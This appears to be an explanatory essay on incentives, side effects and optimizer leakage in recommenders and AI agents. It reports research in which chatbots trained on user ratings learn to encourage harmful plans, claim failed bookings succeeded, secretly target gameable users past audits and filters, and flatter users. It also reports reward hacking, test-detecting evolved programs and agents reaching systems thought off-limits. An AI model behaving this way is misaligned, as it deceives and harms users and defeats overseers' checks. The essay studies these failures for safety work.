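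A designer could get better data from an experiment in which some players practise with a mace without first losing to one. If they still bought the longsword, the designer would know that knowledge of maces doesn't raise spending by itself. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues, who showed that under certain assumptions a recommender can infer what users would have clicked on without the influence. Their method estimates users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over many interactions.

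The designer could also hold knowledge at its original value, as Holtman suggests in a comment on the post. Both opponents then get the same score, whatever the weights, but the matchmaker gets no credit for teaching players something useful. Holtman points out that each further variable the designer treats this way makes the program worse at raising sales, and that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to get that result.

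Armstrong and Gorman mention a different kind of counterfactual, which fixes the outcome of a random future event. The agent's present decisions can't affect such an event, and nothing the agent can observe now is correlated with it. This kind of counterfactual could work for a future coin toss, but not for a player's opinion of a mace, which depends on the match.

### A side effect or something worse?

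Carey and colleagues warned that the absence of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy, because an incentive to control the proxy may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control the original variable. The matchmaker, for example, has an incentive to control knowledge and changes the ranking in the process.

In a comment on *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, the researchers who proposed the incentive concept agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even if it has no incentive to control it, and said this is especially likely when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. They defended the concept as a way to identify an agent's instrumental goals, the things it would try to bring about to gain utility. To make the distinction clearer, they renamed "control incentive" to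 "instrumental control incentive", the term Everitt and colleagues use in the published paper.

Armstrong said that Gorman liked the new name but that the danger was greater than a side effect. He argued that when the variables share information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the one it should ignore. The reply included a concession that there might be "interesting subtleties" here. Holtman had changed his wording for similar reasons, and says that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive instead of removing it.

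The right description of the matchmaker depends on why players buy maces. If learning to use a mace makes people want one even when they think the weapons are equal, the matchmaker has a permitted reason to choose the opponent with the mace. The change in ranking is then a side effect, and better data would not prevent it. But if players buy the mace only because they think it is better, a correct calculation would give both opponents the same score. In that case, the matchmaker chooses the opponent with the mace because its model wrongly attributes the effect of the ranking to knowledge, a mistake that better data would correct.

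In both cases the matchmaker makes the same choice as the original, manipulative matchmaker, and the company earns the same 20. The company couldn't tell from its sales figures that the safeguard had failed.

The distinction can also depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey gives an example much like the actor and critic: a Q-learner, a program that estimates the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its influence on the future is instrumental if the analyst counts the whole program as the agent, but a side effect if the analyst counts only the part that picks the action. The program is the same either way, so Carey warns that a harmful influence could be finely tuned to the agent's objective even when the diagram shows no incentive.

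### Impact incentives

To test for what Carey calls an impact incentive, which includes side effects, an analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c,

where W_π is the value of W if the agent follows π, and W_π′ is its value under the baseline. In other words, the agent can't do its best without moving W further than c, on average, from where the baseline would have left it.

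Suppose a recommender can show a persuasive video or a neutral one. A user with their original opinions would click on the persuasive video 60% of the time and the neutral one 50% of the time. The persuasive video also moves the user's political views by two points on a ten-point scale, while the neutral one doesn't change them. If the recommender scores videos by how often the user would click with their original opinions, it chooses the persuasive one. It has no instrumental control incentive on the user's views, because changing them doesn't affect its score. But it has an impact incentive relative to the neutral video for any threshold below two points.

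The graphical test for an impact incentive requires a directed path from the decision to W and another from the decision to the utility. Unlike the test for an instrumental control incentive, it doesn't require the path to the utility to go through W. Without a path to W, no policy can change W. If the decision can't affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact by definition. When both paths exist, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an impact incentive.

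This test rarely rules anything out. Any useful agent can affect its own utility, so the test allows for an impact incentive on every variable the agent can affect.

An agent may change a variable even when it has no impact incentive on it. In the example with two swords, both opponents are optimal choices for the matchmaker once the designer restores the original ranking. Because choosing the longsword is optimal, there is no impact incentive on the ranking relative to that choice. But the matchmaker could break the tie by choosing the flashy sword, which would change the player's ranking.

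A designer who wants to limit side effects can add an impact measure, which is a penalty for moving a variable away from a baseline value. In the video example, a penalty of 0.1 clicks per point would lower the persuasive video's score from 0.6 to 0.4, so the recommender would show the neutral video, which scores 0.5.

However, the penalty makes the score depend on the user's views, which Carey notes gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on them. If the baseline is the user's original views, the recommender would gain by reversing a change of mind that came from a friend or a book. Carey considers an impact measure appropriate when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to protect it from every influence, such as extremist material that other people post. He prefers a path-specific objective when users should be free to develop new interests but the system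 shouldn't manipulate them.

An impact measure can also be hard to calculate, because nobody can observe the same person under both policies. Carey suggests comparing the spread of opinions in the population under each policy, which an experiment can measure. This comparison would miss changes that cancel out. If the videos moved 1,000 people from left to right and 1,000 from right to left, the spread would stay the same.

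### Stability

An agent with a path-specific objective can still change the delicate variable as a side effect, so the objective is safe only if that variable is stable, meaning hard to harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is stable but easy to manipulate with a puzzle box. The box opens easily for someone who presses the right places, but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a hammer.

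In computer security, some safeguards protect against accidents but not against attackers. For example, some systems make users type a phrase such as "delete my_repo" before deleting a folder of code, but an attacker can type the phrase too. A secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives are meant for variables that are similarly safe from accidents but not from deliberate attack.

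Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. They also think stability may be a reasonable assumption for something a designer can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward.

Proving that a variable is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result. By definition, some actions would harm a delicate variable, so the designer has to show that an agent with other goals is unlikely to take them. How likely the agent is to do so depends on its goals, the actions available to it and the people it affects. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They say that earlier proposals for removing control incentives also rely on the assumption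 of stability, without acknowledging it.

The puzzle box may also make side effects seem more random than they are. Suppose pressing the places that open the box also plays musical notes. A child who wants to hear the notes will soon open the box, even without caring whether it opens. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who, given their current view of the world, finds radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender designed only to interest this user will radicalise them, even though showing posts at random might have done little harm. The researchers call these incentivised side effects and leave them to future work.

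### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also measured side effects in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a sample of users, and a neural network picks an article for each one. A click earns the network a point and makes that type of user more likely to appear again. Users also become slightly more interested in the type of article they see.

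The networks learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts them to make better recommendations. Training runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the program also replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This copying favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a path-specific objective for the scores that decide which networks to copy. They tried each of their three ways of predicting the delicate state, here the users' preferences.

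Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. The networks' accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. User loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers intended.

But preferences still drifted. They also drifted, though less, when the program chose articles at random. The simulated users become more interested in anything they see, so every policy changes their preferences.

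An accurate recommender changes a user's interests more than a random one does, even if its score doesn't depend on those changes at all. Suppose a user's interest in the 10 topics adds up to 100%, with 19% for a favourite and 9% for each of the others. Each time the user sees an article, interest in its topic rises by 0.3 percentage points, and all the interests then shrink slightly so that they still add up to 100%. If the recommender always shows the favourite topic, the user's interest in it rises from 19% to 40% after 100 articles. If it shows 100 random articles instead, that interest falls to about 17% on average, because the user's interests become more even.

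The researchers also tested context swapping, a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed. It moves each network to a different set of users at every step, so the network benefits less from having changed its previous users. Because the network returns to the same users at regular intervals, swapping weakens the incentive to change them but doesn't remove it.

Context swapping seemed to work well at first only because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, so they showed users their preferred topics more often, and preferences ended up drifting more. A designer who had stopped the test early would have picked the wrong method.

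Krueger and colleagues' simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so it can't show whether real people do or how quickly. If the simulated users grew bored with repeated topics instead, the same recommendations would change their preferences differently, and the ranking of the methods might change. The results are more informative as a counterexample, because one simulated world in which preferences drift without a control incentive is enough to show that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee stable preferences.

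The simulation also measures how much users' preferences change, not whether the change is harmful. A new love of gardening counts as drift, and so does a new obsession with a conspiracy theory. Farquhar and colleagues could not measure how good the final preferences were, because they did not know which preferences would be desirable.

The experiment also does not test Armstrong and Gorman's stronger objection. The matchmaker failed because it had to learn from data how players with their original ranking would behave, and it learned the wrong rule. In the simulation, the researchers could set users' preferences to any value and calculate the resulting clicks from known equations. A real platform would have to estimate those clicks from users whose preferences, knowledge and habits had all changed together.

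## What happens when a channel of influence is missing from the designer's graph?

Armstrong and Gorman's diagram of the matchmaker has only two routes to purchases, the player's ranking of the weapons and the player's knowledge of the game. Holtman pointed out that this leaves out other routes, such as robbing players so that they have to buy replacements.

Holtman's version of the diagram adds a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases. This arrow stands for every route that nobody has listed separately. A designer who thinks of another route can split it off and give it its own variable, as Holtman does with knowledge of the game.

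With or without the extra arrow, the matchmaker has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking once the score uses the player's original ranking. But the test for incentives checks only the paths in the graph, so if the graph has no variable for robbery, the test can't rule out an incentive to have players robbed.

A missing arrow can also undermine the guarantee for the blocked variable itself. For example, a company might infer users' "original" opinions from recent clicks that its own posts have already influenced.

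### Three posts

Suppose a recommender can show a recipe, a slanted news story, or a clip of a customer insulting a waiter. The posts earn clicks through their content, by changing users' opinions, and by changing users' moods. The designers want to block the route through opinions, and nobody has thought of moods. The figures are clicks per ten users:

| Post | Content | Changed opinion | Changed mood | All live clicks | Live clicks minus opinion effect | Clicks in a simulation without moods |
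|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slanted story | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Insult clip | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Ordinary training rewards all live clicks, so the recommender picks the slanted story. The designers then estimate how many clicks come from changed opinions and subtract them from the live count. This lowers the slanted story's score from 7 to 3, and the recommender switches to the insult clip, which scores 6. The block works as intended because changing opinions no longer raises the score, but the recommender makes users angry instead.

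If the designers score posts in a simulation that holds opinions fixed and leaves out moods, the insult clip scores only 3 and the recommender picks the recipe.

On paper, both blocked scores are the path-specific objective E[U(a, Z_ā)], where Z is the user's opinions. The difference appears once mood, M, is included. Live scoring computes

E[U(a, Z_ā, M_a)],

where M_a is the mood that the post actually produces. The simulation computes

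E[U(a, Z_ā, M₀)],

where M₀ is the same mood whatever the post. Training can shift the recommender to a missing channel only if the score includes feedback that has travelled through that channel.

Even with live scoring, the recommender picks the insult clip only because its mood effect of 3 is larger than the recipe's lead of 2 in content. If anger brought in just one click, the recommender would pick the recipe. An incomplete graph can therefore be good enough when the permitted routes bring in many clicks and the missing ones bring in few.

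The simulation gives the recommender no incentive either to make people angry or to avoid it. If the recipe is unavailable, the slanted story and the insult clip tie at 3. A recommender that breaks ties at random then shows the clip half the time, and real users get as angry as before, though their anger is now a side effect.

Suppose the company gets the simulation's figures by fitting it to live clicks, after subtracting the effect of opinions. The simulation has no variable for mood, so the fit attributes all 6 of the insult clip's clicks to content, and the recommender picks the clip again. The same mechanism doubled the weight on experience in the retirement example after the employer deleted age.

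A company with an independent estimate of the value of each post's content could notice that the graph is incomplete. It would expect 3 clicks from the insult clip and see 6, but it could not tell from that gap which channel is missing.

### Is mood a real channel?

In their work for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues treat mood as a realistic channel of influence. People usually read a post before they decide whether to "like" it, so a recommender can affect the feedback by affecting the reader's mood. They note that the incentive to do this exists even when the interaction is a single post, although the effect is stronger over longer interactions.

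An experiment with companion chatbots provides some support for this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) compared five kinds of manipulative farewell with a control condition. All five kept people in the conversation longer and led them to send more messages and write more words. Anger statistically explained part of the increase in messages and words, but this result is less secure. The experiment varied the farewells and not the anger itself, so something else about the farewells could have caused both the anger and the extra messages.

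In this experiment, people who were annoyed with a chatbot often stayed to answer it, though they might have been expected to leave. A designer who had drawn only a path through enjoyment would have missed this path through annoyance.

### The circuit that became a radio

The difference between live and simulated scoring also appears in electronics. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits designed by an evolutionary program. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, but the program had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. It scored each design by setting the switches and measuring the real circuit's output, then kept the best designs and combined them into new ones.

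Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The scoring rule helped these circuits by rewarding a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had found that evolution made no progress without this reward. The rule also sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

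Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. In earlier experiments, some worked only while Layzell had an oscilloscope attached to measure them, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory filtered its power supply. The missing channel in that case was probably tiny disturbances in the voltage. Software can also be less isolated than its designers think. In 2026, two leading AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems that the developers had believed the agents could not access.

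Bird and Layzell argue that evolving such a radio in a simulation is practically impossible. Whoever writes the simulation has to specify in advance how a circuit can interact with its surroundings, and nobody would have thought to include the computers' radio signals. They regard this as a drawback because they were interested in how evolution produces new kinds of sensor, but it is an advantage for a designer who wants to limit an optimizer to known channels.

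But when the researchers simulated evolved circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The physical circuits probably relied on something else, perhaps in the programmable switches. If Layzell had scored designs only in that simulation, he would have rejected real oscillators along with the radios.

### An incentive from outside the learner

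The missing channel can also be in the training procedure. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner will improve its results by changing its own future inputs. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what users like, but also by making users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues later used the simulated recommender from this study.

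They built a small game to test this, in which a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In each round it defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. They didn't want it to cooperate, because that would mean giving up reward now to improve its future situation. In a recommender, the equivalent would be showing a less suitable post today to make the user easier to predict tomorrow.

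Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the same outer loop as in the recommender. This loop regularly replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward and the instruction to ignore later rounds had not changed.

A learner that cooperates with probability p in every round earns (p − 1)/2 on average, which is −0.5 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Within a round, training still pushes the learner towards defecting. But the outer loop compares learners by their results, and cooperative learners tend to do better because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation. A diagram of one learner and one round would correctly show no path from the current choice to a later reward that the learner counts,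 but it would omit the outer loop, which decides which learners survive.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested a Q-learner, which chooses actions by estimating the reward of each. It also counted only the current reward, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

The Q-learner couldn't observe its previous move, but it usually repeated that move, so its current move was a good proxy. Most of the rewards it recorded for cooperating therefore came after it had cooperated in the previous round, and likewise for defecting. Suppose the current move matches the previous one in a share q of cases, for both moves. The average recorded reward is then 0.5 − q for defecting and q − 1 for cooperating. If q is above 0.75, cooperating looks better, even though defecting would earn more in any given round.

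Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment, reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, but it did not work well in the recommender. Some cooperation remained in small populations with very frequent selection, reaching 20% in one case.

Adding the outer loop to the recommender made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, but only once the recommender was fairly accurate. It also changed who used the service. Satisfied users return more often, so a single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by losing users it predicts poorly, without changing anyone's opinions. A graph whose only path runs through users' opinions would leave out this effect.

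The experiment shows that changing the training procedure can increase drift even if the designers don't change what they ask the learner to do.

Users on a real platform would also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models a population that changes partly in response to a predictive model and partly for outside reasons, and studies when repeated retraining can keep up. A recommender that keeps up with its users may still be changing them. For example, it could make them angrier and then learn to predict angry users well.

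### User approval in a released product

Companies also run an outer loop when they test new versions of a product on users and release the ones that do well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

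The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

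User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. If flattery made people approve, it helped the model at both stages, and the release decision was not an independent check on the training. However, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. It is an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

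### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such ratings directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected a batch of conversations, then trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

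| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, such as drug use | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree, even with extreme views |

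The chatbot behaved well before this training, except in some conversations where users asked whether to try something harmful. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Versions of Gemma 2, another family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

These results assume that every user rewards bad behaviour. In the setting about personal problems, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the background information didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

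Such targeting is hard to detect with spot checks. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting either. With 2% gameable users, the chatbot's scores were the same after training as before.

### Countermeasures and subtler manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy worked.

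The other remedy was to have a separate language model read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the manipulation. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

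The result resembles the switch from the slanted story to the insult clip. The filter blocked the lie, but the rating still rewarded anything else that kept the user happy. Steering users away from the trip can also earn approval, because a user who no longer wants the trip doesn't mind that the tool has failed. The chatbot had learned some steering even without the filter, so the filter probably made an existing tactic more common rather than creating a new one.

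The filter failed differently when users talked about personal problems or politics. It recognised much of the harmful behaviour and removed it from the training data, but the chatbot learned from the borderline conversations that remained and later produced replies that the filter would have rejected.

A filter or adviser also adds a path to the graph, because the chatbot's words affect the filter's or adviser's verdict, which in turn affects what the chatbot learns. Ward and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to deceive a helper that advises people on what feedback to give. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training models to give true answers carries a similar risk, because it can inadvertently reward subtler deception that is harder to detect.

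### Would real users give the same feedback?

Williams and colleagues tested simulated users instead of real ones, partly for ethical reasons. Simulated users can be sensitive to small choices in their setup. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), researchers told simulated users to say "please", "thank you" and "sorry" less often. This change alone moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category and lowered the tested agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%. The manipulation rates that Williams and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to the rates in a real product.

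Their experiment also shows that moving training into a simulation doesn't by itself remove the incentive to manipulate. The recommender with three posts chose the recipe because its simulation left out moods. The simulated users in this experiment did respond to flattery and false reassurance, so the training rewarded both.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that such channels exist outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower users, for example by undermining their judgement. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This correlation suggests that the ratings would often reward such conversations, but it doesn't show what training on the ratings would do.

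A follow-up suggests that the optimizer must also happen to use a channel before training can reward it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 language models on an equal mix of gameable and other users. Their method compared five replies to the same message instead of picking the extremes from a large batch of conversations. This makes a harmful reply that a model almost never gives less likely to enter training.

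Two models without safety training exploited gameable users heavily in the setting about personal problems. Safety-trained models of about the same size exploited them little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training protected the models by making harmful replies too rare for the new training to reinforce. The protection was not reliable across settings. Larger models exploited users less in one setting but more in the other two.

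A model could earn more approval from gameable users without giving harmful replies, as the recommender could with the recipe. In the two settings where users asked for advice, asking the user a question also raised the simulated rating, while refusing to help or referring the user to a professional lowered it.

Testing the models before training would not have shown which ones would go wrong. In the setting about personal problems, the 4, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of one model all started out treating gameable users no worse than others. The 4 billion parameter version continued to do so for the first half of training. Its exploitation of gameable users then rose sharply and ended higher than that of two even smaller versions.

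## Do stronger optimizers leak more?

A recommender can become stronger through harder selection, which means comparing more posts before it shows one. It can also predict clicks with a more flexible model, or gain a wider range of actions, such as writing its own posts instead of picking from a list. These changes often happen together, but they affect leakage differently.

### Harder selection

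Suppose each post's score is the sum of a permitted value, such as the clicks it gets through its content, and a leaked value, such as the clicks it gets by changing users' moods. The two values are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The permitted value has a variance of 1, and the leaked value 0.25. The recommender draws some posts at random and shows the one with the highest score.

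Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in this case, selection raises the two parts of the score in proportion to their variances. On average, a fifth of the winning post's score is therefore leaked value. The score has a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, and the best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score then averages 1.72, of which 0.34 is leaked.

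| Variance of leaked value | Posts compared | Permitted value of winner | Leaked value of winner | Ratio of leaked to permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1 |

Comparing 1,000 posts instead of 10 roughly doubles the leaked value, but it also doubles the permitted value. Suppose harm is proportional to the leaked value. If a unit of leaked value does less than four times as much harm as a unit of permitted value does good, harder selection is worthwhile in the first two rows. If it does more, the company would have been better off showing a random post. But harm may not be proportional. For example, a user might ignore a mood change of 0.34 and start a fight after one of 0.72.

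The last two rows show how a wider search could affect the results. A recommender that writes its own posts may find ways to change moods that no existing post uses. In this example, that raises the variance of the leaked value to 1. With 1,000 posts, the winning score rises from 3.62 to 4.58 while the permitted value falls from 2.90 to 2.29, so a company that watched only the score would think the product had improved.

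Writing its own posts could also help the recommender find better content. If that raised the variance of the permitted value to 4, the ratio would return to 0.25. The ratio depends on how much the new actions add to each route.

### Rare but large leaks

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, so no single post can win on leaked value alone. Suppose instead that 499 posts in 500 have a leaked value of zero and the other has 11.2, which still gives a variance of 0.25.

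| Posts compared | Permitted value of winner | Leaked value of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 9.69 |

A sample of ten posts seldom includes one of the rare ones, but a sample of 1,000 usually does, and the recommender then picks a rare post however bad its content is. As the sample grows, the permitted value therefore rises at first and then falls, even though the recommender draws from the same posts throughout.

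Heavy-tailed distributions, in which large values become rare only slowly, can have the same effect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal it stands for. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap.

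Some of these results assume that the goal and the gap are independent, which is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when both tails are light. They also give an example in which a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed gap lead to over-optimization.

A designer usually can't use ordinary data to tell which case applies. In the example, a sample of 200 posts has a 67% chance of containing none of the rare ones.

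### The nearest unblocked strategy

The selection model leaves out where new leaks come from. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when a rule forbids a system's best plan, the system will often turn to a very similar plan that the rule doesn't cover.

In his example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. After they give it more computing power, it considers giving people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of banned substances, and it plans to invent a new one. When they penalise forcibly drugging people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and then to pay humans instead.

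Whatever made heroin score well, namely that it produces intense pleasure, also makes the similar plans score well. The penalty removes one plan but leaves the reason for it in place. Yudkowsky expects this to happen under three conditions:

1. The system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search that can find a similar option for the same reason.
2. The domain is too rich for the designer to describe every similar option. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check that no other square works like the centre, but nobody can list every chemical that works like heroin.
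3. The designer can't specify exactly what is valuable. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its designers can define checkmate.

This argument is mainly about a wider range of actions. In the story, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish after the last patch, and the programmers think they have solved the problem. Later it gains the ability to alter people's brains directly, which none of the penalties cover. Selecting harder from a short, fully checked list of actions would not cause this failure.

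In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played a naval wargame in which it used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow these swaps, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One of Eurisko's new designs was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

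Charles Ofria had a similar experience with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. Copying rates still rose after a while, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

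Yudkowsky concludes that an advanced system should choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, rather than from every plan they haven't forbidden. People then don't have to list every bad plan, but the system can't choose good plans that nobody has thought of.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied on the same page that a system built to maximise something "except for these bad cases" looks doomed for many reasons, so he did not expect sensible people to build one. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's preferred design, an agent that seeks human approval, would in practice also search a rich space for the highest score. They disagree largely about whether advanced systems will work that way.

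Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the matchmaker example, asked whether a system could learn the general rule from the patches. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it from breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one. After several such patches, a good learner might infer that it should not break any vases. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise white vases in other rooms and under different lighting.

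It is harder to generalize from vases to a rule nobody has illustrated, such as not locking up small children. Yudkowsky doubts that a few examples would be enough, because a word like "poisonous" seems simple to people but covers a very complicated set of molecules. Armstrong also worried that the system might learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

### Flexible models and mortgages

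On the input side, a stronger optimizer is often a more flexible model, which can combine weak proxies that a simpler one can't use, just as some nonlinear classifiers recovered gender after linear ones had failed. To examine whether this matters in lending, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on American mortgages with both traditional and machine learning models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

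The researchers distinguish two explanations. The flexible model may infer race from the other variables, which they call triangulation. Or its flexibility may let it describe more accurately how the permitted variables affect default, which can also change the gap between groups. In their simulation of a simple credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups, which they attribute mainly to flexibility rather than triangulation.

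An invented lender shows how flexibility alone can widen a gap. Suppose default depends only on savings. The default rate is 16% for people with no savings and 4% for people with either one or two months' income saved. Two groups of equal size have these savings:

| | No savings | One month | Two months | Average prediction, straight-line model | Average prediction, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
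| Group A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Group B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The best straight line predicts default rates of 13.6%, 7.6% and 1.6% for the three levels of savings. Both groups have one month saved on average, so they get the same average prediction. The flexible model learns the true rates, and its average predictions for the two groups differ by 2.4 points. This gap is not leakage, because group membership doesn't help predict default once the lender knows a person's savings.

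A wider gap is therefore not enough to show that a stronger model uses a proxy. The gap may still be concerning, especially if past discrimination caused the difference in savings, but looking for proxies would not fix it.

A more capable model can also rely less on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of language models trained on human preferences, found that models with less capacity relied more on features such as answer length.

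### Two early experiments with agents

Most of the evidence on agents concerns reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the designer wanted. These studies often don't block a variable, so they don't measure leakage directly. But they test whether stronger agents rely more on unwanted ways to score well.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control traffic, set COVID policy, dose insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and also measured the true reward, which the agents did not receive. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

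In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never reached its destination. Someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this.

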